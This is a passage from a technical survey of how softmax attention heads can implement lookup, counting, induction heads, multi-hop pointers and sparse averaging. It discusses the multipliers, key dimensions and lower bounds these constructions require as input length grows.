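and the error is at most 4Be^(−γ) in all three cases. The term j/(2n) never exceeds ½, so it cannot lift a non-match above a match. After multiplication, neighbouring matches are γ apart. The term −1/j also rises with j, but late in the sequence two neighbouring positions differ by only about 1/n², so the multiplier has to grow with n². A causal model can use i² at position i instead, and then no part of the construction depends on the final length.

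Expanding the formula for the latest match gives 2γn·sⱼ + γj, which is the COPY score with λ = 2γn and μ = γ. For n = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, γ is 6 and λ is 12,000, about an eighth of the value in the COPY lemma for the same task. Part of the reduction comes from a tighter bound on the competing positions. The COPY proof treats all n of them as if they scored just below the latest match. In fact, earlier matches score lower by γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, so their exponentials form a geometric series whose sum does not depend on n.

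A single head of this kind cannot avoid the factor of n. Suppose that each key depends only on its own token and position, and that the latest match must get at least 99% of the weight wherever the matches fall. A match at any position must then outscore a match one place earlier by at least ln 99, or about 4.6, so the score of a match rises by about 4,590 over 1,000 positions. A non-match at the last position must also score below a lone match at the first. A match and a non-match at the last position must therefore differ by about 4,600, and this difference grows in proportion to n.

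### Lookup by position

Sometimes a token already holds the number t of the position it needs. The head can then score each position by its squared distance from t:

−γ(j − t)² = γ(2tj − j²) − γt²

The last term is the same for every j, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The other terms equal the inner product of the two-dimensional query γ(t, 1) and key (2j, −j²). The scores form a parabola in j that peaks at j = t.

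Yang and colleagues prove that if the value at each position is the position number itself, and γ ≥ 1, the output is within 1.5e^(−γ) of t. A position at distance k from t has a weight of at most e^(−γk²) and shifts the output by k times that weight. Positions on the left pull the output down and those on the right pull it up, so the total error is no larger than the sum on one side,

e^(−γ) + 2e^(−4γ) + 3e^(−9γ) + …

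The terms after the first add up to less than the integral of x·e^(−γx²) from 1 to infinity. That integral equals e^(−γ)/(2γ), which is at most half of e^(−γ).

A γ just above 5 keeps the error below 0.01 at any length n, because scores keep falling with distance. With one-hot labels, all the wrong positions tie, so the required λ grows with log n. Copying a value of size 1 from among 1,000 positions with the same error limit takes a λ of 12.2.

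The keys now grow with n instead, because they contain j², which reaches a million when n is 1,000. Another option is to write position numbers in binary, with −1 in place of 0. Ten digits cover 1,024 positions. Two equal numbers then have an inner product of 10, and two different ones have at most 8, so the gap is at least 2 and a λ of 6.1 is enough, with no entry larger than 1. But t must also be in binary, and an earlier attention layer that computes a position by averaging outputs it as an ordinary number.

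The most common use of position lookup is finding the previous token, with t = i − 1. The arithmetic transformer uses the parabola for this. Yang and colleagues instead use bounded embeddings that contain j/n and (−1)ʲ. One head attends to the latest even position and another to the latest odd position. Under a causal mask, the previous token is at the latest even position when i is odd and at the latest odd position when i is even, so the feed-forward layer only has to choose between the two heads.

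The sine and cosine embeddings of the original transformer also allow lookup at a fixed distance. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) build an "attention chooser" that looks ℓ places back when the current token is of a chosen type. Each sine–cosine pair is a point on a circle, and a query matrix can rotate the pair at the current position i back by ℓ steps. The inner product of the rotated pair with the pair at position j is the cosine of an angle proportional to i − ℓ − j. Summed over many frequencies, this is highest at j = i − ℓ. The rotation depends on ℓ but not on the current position or the input length, so the same construction works for inputs of different lengths. Their prompts list each edge of a graph as a source, a target and a marker, and a head at the marker can collect the source from two places back and the target from one.

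The parabola works for real numbers as well as positions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, use it to clip a number y to an interval [a, b]. They divide the interval with p evenly spaced grid points L₀, L₁, …, and the head picks the k that minimises k(L₀ + Lₖ − 2y). Apart from a constant factor and a term that is the same for every k, this is the squared distance from Lₖ to y. The output error is at most (b − a)/p from the grid, plus a softmax error that shrinks exponentially with the multiplier times the gap. The gap is zero when y lies midway between two grid points, but this is harmless if both values go to the same output coordinate, because a blend of two neighbouring values is just as accurate.

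### Turning an average into a count

If c of the i earlier tokens have some property, uniform attention computes the fraction c/i. Yang and colleagues recover c by averaging, rescaling and comparing.

The rescaling step is a lookup of position c. The head doesn't have c, only c/i, but if the position embedding supplies 1/i, it can form the query 3(c/i, 1/i). With the key (2j, −j²) the score is

(3/i)(2cj − j²)

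which is the same parabola, flattened by a factor of i but still highest at j = c. A multiplier of n undoes the flattening, since 3n/i is at least 3. The value at position j is j, so the output is within 1.5e^(−3), or 0.075, of the true count.

If n = 10 and one of the first ten tokens has the property, c/i is 0.1. Without the multiplier, the scores at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0 and −0.9, and the output is 1.75. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes them to 3, 0 and −9, and the output to 1.05.

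The comparison happens in the feed-forward layer, which computes

2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾)

This function is 0 up to ¼ and 1 from ¾ on, so it turns an approximate truth value into an exact one. There is no position 0 to look up when the count c is zero, so to test whether c is positive, the head looks up position c + 1 and the feed-forward layer subtracts 1. If the current token has the property, c is positive and no lookup is needed. Otherwise c + 1 is at most i, so the mask does not hide that position. To compare several counts with integer coefficients, such as when testing whether a string has more a's than b's, the head sharpens each lookup by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, here 2, which keeps the combined error below ¼.

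The values can store other facts about j. If each position j stores whether j is odd, the same lookup returns whether c is odd, which decides PARITY.

For n = 1,000, the lookup needs a multiplier of 3,000 and keys of up to a million, both far below the roughly 10¹⁰ that the arithmetic transformer needs to multiply c/i by i.

### Induction heads

A transformer can continue a pattern using two successive lookups. If the text so far contains "Ada Lovelace" and the latest word is "Ada", the model can find the earlier "Ada" and return the word after it. The head that does this is called an induction head. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as outputting, at each position, the token that immediately followed the latest previous occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They credit Bietti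 and colleagues (2023) with an explicit two-layer construction that has one head per layer.

The first layer copies the previous token into each position. The second layer compares the current token with these copies, breaks ties by recency, and returns the token at the position with the highest score. The example below uses a string from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), by the same three researchers. The query comes from the final a, and the scores include the bonus j/(2n) but not yet the multiplier.

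| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| Copy of previous token | – | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |
| Match plus bonus | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Positions 3 and 7 both follow an a, and the head returns b because position 7 is later. If the current token has not occurred before, the highest-scoring position is not a match. The head can also retrieve the copy stored at that position, and the feed-forward layer can then compare it with the current token and output the special symbol if they differ.

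The first layer is essential unless the model is very large. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision is at least proportional to n, even with three symbols. Their proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits f₁, …, fₖ, and Bob has an index and wants the bit at that index. They consider the sequence

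e₁, f₁, e₂, f₂, …, eₖ, fₖ, ?

in which Bob chooses the e's, with a question mark just before the bit he wants and 0 elsewhere. The correct output at the final question mark is Bob's bit. In one layer, a head's output there is a weighted average over all positions, and the weight of each f does not depend on the e before it. Alice can therefore sum up her part of each head's work in one average value vector and the logarithm of one total weight. Her message takes a number of bits proportional to heads × width × precision. No message shorter than k bits can serve for every index, so that product must grow with k, and n is 2k + 1. The bound holds however large the weights are. With two layers, a constant number of heads, a constant width and a number of bits proportional to log n suffice, because the keys in the second layer can depend on the neighbouring token.

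*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) gives a related two-layer construction for the flip-flop language, on which trained transformers make sporadic errors. Strings in this language consist of write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a bit, and the bit after a read must repeat the bit after the latest write. The first layer marks the writes and the bits that follow them. Its score for position j is proportional to j + 1.5 if token j is a write, and to j otherwise. The bonus of 1.5 is large enough to make a token attend to a write one place back, but not two places back. The second layer attends to the latest marked position, using a score proportional to (mark + j/n). At a read, that position holds the bit after the latest write.

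In both layers, the recency bonus depends on the key's position but not the query's. *Exposing Attention Glitches* proves that this matters if one set of weights is to work at every length. Suppose the score also included a multiple of i × j, the product of the two positions. If the coefficient were positive, the last token would outscore a single write at the start of a long enough string. If it were negative, an early write would outscore a recent one in a long enough string.

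### Several hops

The k-hop task repeats the step k times. In the string above, one hop from the final a leads to the b at position 7. The previous b is at position 4, and c follows it, so the second hop ends at position 5 and the answer is c.

Repeating the induction step uses one more layer for every hop. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* gives a construction that needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops, with one head per layer and a constant width, because it composes pointers. After two layers, every position holds the number of the position one hop away. For example, if position 12 holds 7 and position 7 holds 5, then in the third layer position 12 looks up position 7 and reads the 5, which is its two-hop pointer. Every position does this in parallel. The next layer composes two-hop pointers into four-hop pointers, and each later layer doubles the number of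 hops again, so 16 hops take six layers.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* also gives evidence that this depth is close to optimal. If k grows as a fixed power of n, no faster than √n, and the width times the number of heads stays sufficiently below k, then the depth must grow with log k. This result depends on an unproved conjecture that parallel computers cannot quickly tell one long cycle from two shorter ones. Recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size memory from left to right, need either k layers or a width of order n/k⁶.

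Small errors in the pointers do not build up when the head uses the parabola. With γ = 5, if a pointer is off by 0.1, the parabola still peaks closest to the correct whole number, and the lookup's output is off by less than 0.02. The next lookup reduces the error to below 0.01. An average, by contrast, passes on whatever errors its inputs contain.

Transformers can also look up an item without softmax attention. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) replaces it with approximate nearest-neighbour search, which avoids comparing every pair of tokens. This model solves the induction task with a constant number of layers and k hops with depth of order log k, using a width that grows more slowly than n. The earlier constructions do not apply to it directly because its architecture is different.

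### What the published lookups cost

One head in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs relatively small attention weights. The prompt contains T worked examples of H steps each, and the head copies the number of the current step to every position. Its query matrix has a Frobenius norm of 8 log(TH/(ε − 2ε′)), where ε is the permitted error and ε′ is the error of an earlier network that multiplies two numbers. With ε = ¼ and ε′ = 1/16, the norm is 8 log(8TH), or about 53 for ten examples of ten steps each.

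The norm is this small because the head has nothing to search for. The input embedding already marks the last step, and after a feed-forward layer the marker is ½ there and 1 everywhere else. The score is minus the multiplier times the product of the two markers. The last step therefore leads by ½ before multiplication, or by ¼ when the last step is itself the query, however long the prompt is. Earlier positions also attend to a later one, which a causal mask would prevent. (The published proof omits a factor of the step number in the leakage, but the 8 in front of the logarithm leaves enough room for it.)

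The table compares this head with the others. Temperature is the reciprocal of the multiplier, so a temperature of 1/n means multiplying the scores by n.

| Source | Item retrieved | Gap | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Zhang and colleagues | one marked step | ¼ | query norm 8 log(TH/(ε − 2ε′)) |
| *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* | highest-ranked match | δ | λ = 8M ln(2nM/ε)/δ², with M ≥ n if ranks are positions |
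| *Exposing Attention Glitches* | latest write | order 1/n | queries scaled by order n log n |
| Yang and colleagues | latest match or previous token | order 1/n | temperature 1/n, or position embeddings of size n |
| Yang and colleagues | the same, without using n | order 1/n² | temperature 1/i², or position embeddings of size i² |
| Yang and colleagues | position c, from the average c/i | order 1/n | temperature 1/n with embeddings of size n², or embeddings of size n³ |
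| *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* | end of k hops | order 1/n² | hard attention, then softmax with rounding |

The flip-flop paper puts its factor in the key matrix, and "queries scaled" is how Yang and colleagues describe it.

Most of the spread comes from the gap. For a single match and a gap of δ, the rule for segment heads becomes

λ = (1/δ) · ln(2Bn/ε)

With a constant gap, λ grows only logarithmically with n. For δ = 1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises λ from 12.2 to 19.1. If the gap is 1/n, the same change raises λ from about 12,200 to 19 million, and if it is 1/n², from 12 million to about 2 × 10¹³. The logarithm can disappear when scores fall off steadily on both sides of the highest-scoring position. Yang and colleagues use this to reduce n log n to n for the flip-flop language.

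They consider the factor of n optimal, citing Hahn (2020). Hahn showed that changing one input token changes a softmax transformer's output by at most order 1/n if the weights are fixed, the position embeddings are bounded and the feed-forward layers' output cannot jump. That result alone does not rule out a multiplier of order log n, because the softmax exponentiates the scores, and a multiplier of that order is enough for the head that copies a marked step. The factor of n is necessary when a single head must pick the latest of many possible matches.

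## Averaging any chosen subset, and the key dimension it requires

The heads described so far match positions by a fixed rule, such as "same segment" or "latest equals sign". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study a task in which every position names its own matching set. They call it q-sparse averaging. Each of the n positions holds a data vector with d′ coordinates and length at most 1, its own position number, and a list of q positions. The output must lie within ε of the mean of the data at the listed positions. (Here q is a number, not a query vector.)

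With segments, any two matching sets are either identical or disjoint, so one label per token describes them all. When each position can choose any subset, the sets can partly overlap. For example, if position 1 lists {2, 5, 7} and position 2 lists {2, 6, 7}, the sets share only tokens 2 and 7, so one label per token can't describe both. There are 166 million ways to choose three positions out of 1,000, and the same 1,000 keys have to work for all of them.

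One-hot keys solve the task if the query has a 1 in each of the q listed places. But they need n coordinates, and the aim is to use a number close to q.

### Keys as the corners of a polytope

The score of a key measures how far the key lies in the query's direction. If a plane perpendicular to the query moves toward the keys from far away in that direction, the first keys it touches have the highest score. They are the corners of one face of the smallest polytope that encloses all the keys. If the q listed keys are exactly the corners of a face, a query can give them equal top scores, and a large enough multiplier λ then puts almost all the attention weight on them, in equal shares.

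In two dimensions the polytope is a polygon. A query can pick out any single corner, which is why two coordinates were enough to look up any position, but it can only pick out a pair if the two corners are neighbours. In three dimensions, an edge can join every pair of corners only if there are at most four corners. From four dimensions on, the number of corners no longer matters. In general, 2q dimensions allow n points, for any n, to be placed so that every q of them form a face. The standard example is the cyclic polytope:

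key at j = (j, j², …, j^(2q))

With these keys, a query can turn the score into any polynomial of degree 2q in j, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores. For a set S, the right choice is

score at j = −∏ (j − s)², with one factor for each s in S

which is 0 on S and −1 or lower elsewhere. For q = 1 this is the parabola used for position lookup. For S = {1, 2, 5}, positions 3, 4 and 6 score −16, −36 and −400.

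Sanford and colleagues use this polytope in a version of their construction with unlimited precision, where the dimension m is of order d′ + q regardless of n and ε. Here d′ is the number of coordinates that carry the data. The drawback is that the keys contain very large numbers. With n = 1,000 and q = 3, they have entries of 10¹⁸, and the head must add terms of that size with an error below 1, which takes about 60 bits.

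For limited precision, they use random corners instead. Each key has m′ coordinates, and a coin toss decides whether each is +1/√m′ or −1/√m′. If m′ is at least a constant times q log n, there is a choice of signs for which all small groups of keys are nearly perpendicular at once. (In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements, this is called the restricted isometry property.) A lemma from that field then supplies, for every set S of q positions, a query h with

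h · kⱼ = 1 for j in S

|h · kⱼ| ≤ ½ for all other j

‖h‖ ≤ 2√q

The gap is therefore at least ½. Using the sum of the q listed keys as the query would be simpler, but the keys overlap slightly, so the listed positions would get unequal scores and unequal weights in the average. In the worst case these overlaps all add up, and keeping their total small by bounding each pair's overlap takes a dimension of order q² log n.

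The multiplier is 2 ln(4n/ε), rounded up, which is the MEAN lemma's formula for a gap of ½ and values of at most 1. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the multiplier is 26. Each listed position gets a weight within a factor of 1 ± ε/2 of 1/q, every other position gets at most ε/(2n), and the total error is at most ε.

The total dimension is of order d′ + q log n, and the precision p is of order log((q/ε) log n) bits. The construction needs these bits because rounding a query makes the scores of the listed positions slightly unequal. Squaring the input length adds only about one bit of precision.

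In the proof, the constant in front of q log n is 16 times an unspecified factor. If that factor were 1, averaging three positions out of 1,000 would require 332 matching coordinates, about a third of what one-hot keys use. Averaging three out of a million would require 663.

The query, key and value matrices in this proof contain only zeros and ones, because they only copy coordinates. Their largest entry and their spectral norm are 1 at every input length. The multiplier is in the vectors that enter the attention layer, because a feed-forward network has already written the key and the multiplied query into them. For n = 1,000, q = 3 and ε = 0.01, the multiplied query can have a norm of about 90. The network looks it up in a table with an entry for each of the 166 million subsets. Sanford and colleagues let the feed-forward network compute any function and don't count its size, so m measures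 the demands on attention and not the size of the whole model.

In their experiments, training produces a similar attention pattern. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) proves that gradient descent learns a version with one list per input.

### What a smaller dimension costs

Search engines that represent documents as vectors face the same geometric problem. They give each document and each query a vector of length 1 and return the documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask what dimension the vectors need so that, for every set of q documents, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than any document outside it.

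Their proof takes the queries for two different sets. Some document i belongs only to the first set and some document j only to the second. One query scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the other scores j above i by at least 2γ. Document vectors are at most 2 apart, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

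(number of sets of size q) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^m

The random polytope has a gap of 0.144 for q = 3 once its queries are scaled to length 1. For n = 1,000, any set of keys with that gap needs at least 8 dimensions.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) closes most of the distance between 8 and several hundred in terms of growth rates. When q is much smaller than n, the best possible gap is about 1/√q, however many dimensions are used. The paper proves that a dimension of order q log(n/q) is both necessary and sufficient for a gap of this order. The random polytope's gap is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible, and its dimension is of the smallest possible order when q is much smaller than n.

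The table gives the gap at length 1 and the multiplier that gap requires when n = 1,000, q = 3 and ε = 0.01.

| Keys | Matching coordinates | Guaranteed gap | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot | n | 1/√q | 22 |
| random polytope | order q log n | 1/(4√q) | 89 |
| smallest possible dimension | 2q + 1 | 2(2n)^(−2q)(2q)^(−1/4) | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The last row may be too pessimistic, since the true gap could be larger than the guaranteed one. But the lower bound from Bangachev and colleagues implies that if the dimension is only a fixed multiple of q, the gap must shrink as a power of n. The multiplier then has to grow as a power of n instead of logarithmically. (A search engine only needs the right documents to score above the rest, while an average also needs them to score equally. Lower bounds on the dimension therefore carry over to averaging, but constructions may not.)

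Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly for every pair out of 100 documents and needed more than 18 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues used a different training loss and got close to the theoretical minimum of 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The higher requirement therefore seems to come from the loss rather than the geometry.

### A lower bound from two people comparing sets

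Sanford and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for any gap and any size of weights, provided the vector at each position consists of m numbers with p bits each. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a subset of {1, 2, 3} and want to know whether the subsets share an element. They can find out using a layer for 3-sparse averaging with seven positions.

Position 7 holds Alice's list. For each element i, she lists position 2i − 1 if she has i and position 2i if she does not. Bob fills in the data at positions 1 to 6. He writes +1 at position 2i − 1 if he has i, and −1 everywhere else. If Alice has {1, 3} and Bob has {2, 3}, the input looks like this:

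| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's data | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| On Alice's list | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The mean at position 7 is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3. Only a shared element can contribute +1. The mean is therefore −1 if the subsets are disjoint and at least −1 + 2/q if they overlap, so a layer with an error of at most 1/(2q) can distinguish the two cases.

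To run the layer together, Alice computes its input vector at position 7 and sends that vector to Bob, which takes m·p bits. Bob knows everything else, so he can compute the output and read off the answer.

Alice's message must be at least q bits long for Bob to always answer correctly. Suppose she sent the same message for two different subsets. Some element belongs to only one of them. If Bob held only that element, he would give the same answer for both subsets, and one answer would be wrong. Alice therefore needs 2^q different messages, so m·p ≥ q.

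The same reasoning gives a stronger bound without the disjointness problem. Any two different lists at position n must produce different vectors there, because the data could be +1 at a position that only one of the lists contains and −1 everywhere else. So m·p is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists, and this logarithm is at least q log₂((n − 1)/q). When d′ is small, the random polytope exceeds this bound only by a factor of order p.

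For three positions out of 1,000, however, the stronger bound is only 28 bits, enough to write down the list. A single high-precision coordinate could hold that much, so Sanford and colleagues use geometry again to show that one coordinate is not enough. They assume that keys depend only on position, that queries depend only on position and the list, and that values are the data themselves. Planes in m dimensions can split n points in at most about n^(m+1) ways, and the head needs a different split for every possible list, so m must be nearly q even with unlimited precision. It is an open question whether a layer could use fewer dimensions if its keys could also depend on the data or the lists.

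Other architectures do much worse at this task. A fully connected network needs a first layer of width at least nd′/2, and a recurrent network needs at least (n − 1)/2 bits of memory, even for q = 1.

### Matching pairs and matching triples

In sparse averaging, the input specifies which positions each position should average. Sanford and colleagues also consider tasks in which the relevant positions must be found from the numbers they hold. Each position i holds a whole number xᵢ, and w is a fixed whole number. In pair matching, the task is to determine, for each xᵢ, whether some xⱼ makes xᵢ + xⱼ a multiple of w. In triple matching, it is to determine whether xᵢ and two other numbers add up to a multiple of w.

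One head with three-dimensional keys solves pair matching. It converts each number into an angle θ = 2πx/w and uses

query at i = λ(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1)

key at j = (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ, 0)

score = λ cos(θᵢ + θⱼ)

A matching token scores λ, and so does a blank token with the key (0, 0, 1), which the input always contains. All other tokens score less. The blank has a value of 0 and every other token has a value of 1, so with b matches the output is close to b/(b + 1). This is near 0 with no match and near ½ or higher with at least one, and a feed-forward layer rounds it to 0 or 1. As with labels on a circle, the low dimension makes the gap between λ and the lower scores small, of order 1/w² as a fraction of λ. The proof therefore sets λ to w² ln(6n), which is 8.7 million for n = 1,000 and w = 1,001.

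Triple matching is far harder for a single layer. The product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision must be at least of order n/log log n, whatever the weights. The proof again uses two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a subset. In an example with seven positions and w = 20, position 1 holds a 0. Alice fills positions 2 to 4, writing 2, 3 and 4 for the elements she has and 1 for those she lacks. Bob fills positions 5 to 7 the same way, using 18, 17 and 16. The 0 belongs to a matching triple exactly when Alice and Bob share an element, because one of her numbers and one of his add up to 20 only in that case.

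Each of them now holds half of the input, so they can compute the output at position 1 by exchanging partial sums for each head, much as in the proof about induction heads. This takes on the order of heads × m × p × log log n bits. Their subsets can have up to (n − 1)/2 elements, so the number of bits must grow in proportion to n.

Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, prove a similar result for unlimited precision. A single layer fails at triple matching unless its width, number of heads or output network size grows as a power of n. Their proof has to limit the size of the output network, whereas the one by Sanford and colleagues does not. If precision and the output network were both unlimited, a head could average the values xⱼ·w^(−j), which packs the whole input into the digits of one number, and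 the output network could unpack it.

The limit comes from scoring tokens in pairs. If a head instead scores every pair (j, k) for each i, five dimensions are enough for triple matching, but the head must compute n³ scores. Kozachinskiy and colleagues design a variant that takes less than cubic time.

Ordinary attention can also handle triples whose members lie within K positions of each other. Each position lists its 2K + 1 neighbours, including itself, and a sparse average copies each neighbour into a separate coordinate. A feed-forward layer then checks every combination. The dimension is of order K log n.

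### Rank and the number of heads

Real models divide their width among many heads. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, note that most still give each head a key dimension, or rank, of 64 to 128, though width has grown from 512 to 8,192. They study nearest-neighbour search, in which tokens are unit vectors with d coordinates and the output is the token closest to a given vector y.

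A single head of rank d solves this for any number of tokens by using the inner product with y as the score. Looking up a position took only two dimensions because the designer could choose the keys, but here the data are the keys and y can point in any direction.

A head of rank r sees the tokens along only r directions. Amsel and colleagues prove that for an error of order 1/d, even with only two tokens, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

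2^(d − (r+1) log₂(2d/r))

For d = 128 and r = 8, this is a constant times 2⁸³ heads, whereas the usual practice is to use d/r = 16. If the permitted error ε stays fixed as d grows, the required number of heads is at least d/r raised to a power of order 1/ε. The bounds hold even with unlimited precision, and even if each head computes its attention weights by some rule other than softmax.

For other tasks, many small heads are better. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) considers relations that the weights must store, such as one fixed target for each word in a vocabulary. Storing E relations among V words with vectors of width d requires a total key dimension, summed over all heads, of at least order (E/d) log(V²/E). With 50,000 words, one target each and a width of 1,000, this is several hundred, up to a constant factor. Since there are more words than coordinates,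 the words' vectors overlap, and every relation a head stores adds noise to its other relations. Splitting the same total dimension among more heads reduces this noise because each head stores fewer relations.

The number of heads can also matter when the output is not a plain mean. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), the target is a scaled sum of the squared lengths of the q chosen tokens. With H heads and d coordinates per token, the mean squared error is at least 1 − (q + d)H/(qd). For q = 4 and d = 100, that is 0.74 with one head, 0.48 with two and 0.22 with three. With four, the bound is negative and no longer rules out zero error. This result assumes that the attention layer reads the raw tokens. If a feed-forward layer computed the squared lengths first, a single head could average them.

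*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that combine D separate searches, such as the largest number in the input plus the smallest, where D = 2. With D heads, two dimensions per head are enough, and the number of parameters grows as a power of 1/ε whose exponent does not depend on n. With fewer heads, the number of parameters must be at least of order (1/ε)^k, where k grows in proportion to n. For the largest-plus-smallest task with n = 1,000 and a single two-dimensional head, k is 61. With 64 dimensions in that head, k is 2.8, so the bound is much weaker at realistic head sizes. The bound also assumes that no weight exceeds 1. If the weights' norms may grow as n^(1/ε), the exponent no longer depends on n.

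### Several layers

The two-person argument does not extend easily to deeper models. To run a second layer, Alice and Bob would need the first layer's output at all n positions, and exchanging that much information would already let them send each other their whole subsets. For triple matching, the inputs used in the proof are also too easy for a deeper model. They always have a 0 at position 1, so the model only has to determine whether two of the other numbers match. Two layers with one head each can do this, with the first doing pair matching and the second checking whether any position found a match.

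Other tasks also become easy with a second layer. *InfoFlow* (2026) gives the example of finding the smallest value of 2(1 + xₛ · xₜ) over all pairs of tokens. This is hard for one layer, but two layers with a single six-dimensional head each can do it with order 1/ε parameters. For nearest-neighbour search between two tokens, Amsel and colleagues replace the full-rank head with a majority vote among random rank-1 heads. Each head picks the right token slightly more than half the time, so a first layer with order d³/ε² heads gives a reliable majority, and a second layer retrieves the winning token. But they conjecture that no transformer of fixed size and rank below d, whatever its depth, can find the nearest neighbour among arbitrarily many tokens.

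Sanford and colleagues conjecture that triple matching stays hard at any depth, meaning that the product of heads, dimension, precision and layers must grow as a power of n. They argue informally that each output can draw on at most about as many inputs as this product. If the product is well below √n, probably no position ever combines two members of a randomly placed triple. In their best construction, dimension times depth is of order n², and each layer processes one batch of the possible pairs. Kozachinskiy and colleagues add the task of deciding whether two given relations connect one item to another through some third item, for which no solution with a constant number of layers is apparent.

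Experiments offer only weak support for the conjecture about triples. In *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), small models with ordinary attention did worse at triple matching than models with three-way interactions, even with extra layers and data. All the inputs had 16 numbers, so the results don't show how the required size grows with n.

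## How large attention scores must be as inputs grow

The constructions so far prove that certain multipliers are large enough. For lookup, the softmax also sets a minimum that holds for any choice of weights and grows with the length of the input.

### The smallest scores that allow a lookup

Suppose all of a query's scores lie between −C and C, with the multiplier included. Position 1 gets the most weight if it scores C and the other n − 1 positions score −C. Its weight is then

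1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2C))

For this to reach 1 − η, the term (n − 1)e^(−2C) can be at most η/(1 − η), which means that

2C ≥ ln( (n − 1)(1 − η) / η )

With a million tokens and η = 0.01, C must be at least 9.2.

The same inequality limits how much weight a head with bounded scores can give to one position. If the scores stay between −5 and 5, one position can get up to 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 69% among 10,000, and only 2% among a million. In general, if the scores for n tokens stay between −C and C, no weight can exceed e^(2C)/n. The entropy of the weights, which equals log k when k positions share the weight equally, is therefore at least log n − 2C. Its maximum is log n, so the ratio of the entropy to its maximum tends to 1 as the input grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete dispersion. It happens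 in any softmax transformer with fixed weights, a finite vocabulary and bounded position embeddings, because these conditions keep the scores bounded.

A score cannot exceed ‖QᵀK‖·R², where R is the length of the longest input vector, so the bound on C is also a bound on the parameter norm:

‖QᵀK‖ ≥ ln( (n − 1)(1 − η) / η ) / (2R²)

For vectors of length 1 and a million tokens, the spectral norm of the product must be at least 9.2. Real models usually normalise their vectors to a length of about the square root of the width. With a width of 4,096, R² is 4,096 and the minimum falls to 0.0022. This is a very weak requirement, although a norm that small is enough only if all the head's queries and keys lie along the direction that the matrix stretches most.

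The constructions come very close to this minimum. As with averages, a stray weight of η can cause an error of 2Bη, so η must be at most ε/(2B) for an accuracy of ε. For n = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the scores must span at least 12.200. One-hot keys with the multiplier ln(2Bn/ε) produce scores that span 12.206.

A head that has to work for many different inputs may need scores that span a far larger range. For example, the single head that picks the latest of many matches needed a range of about 4,600 for 1,000 tokens.

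### Contexts without a guaranteed gap

In a construction, the designer chooses the keys and so knows the gap between the highest attention score and the next. In ordinary text that gap may be small, and longer texts contain more tokens that score close to the highest. Theorists study this by drawing the tokens or their scores at random, or by assuming a simple geometry, and asking how the multiplier λ must grow with n. When λ is far below a critical scale, attention averages over many tokens, and when it is far above, attention concentrates on one. A lookup needs λ far above the critical scale, while a head that should combine a few relevant tokens needs λ near it. Published estimates of that scale range from √log n to a power of n.

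Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, start from a very symmetrical case. All tokens are vectors of length 1, any two of them have the same inner product ρ, and Q, K and V are identity matrices. Each token then scores λ with itself and λρ with every other token, so its weight on itself is

e^λ / (e^λ + (n − 1)e^(λρ))

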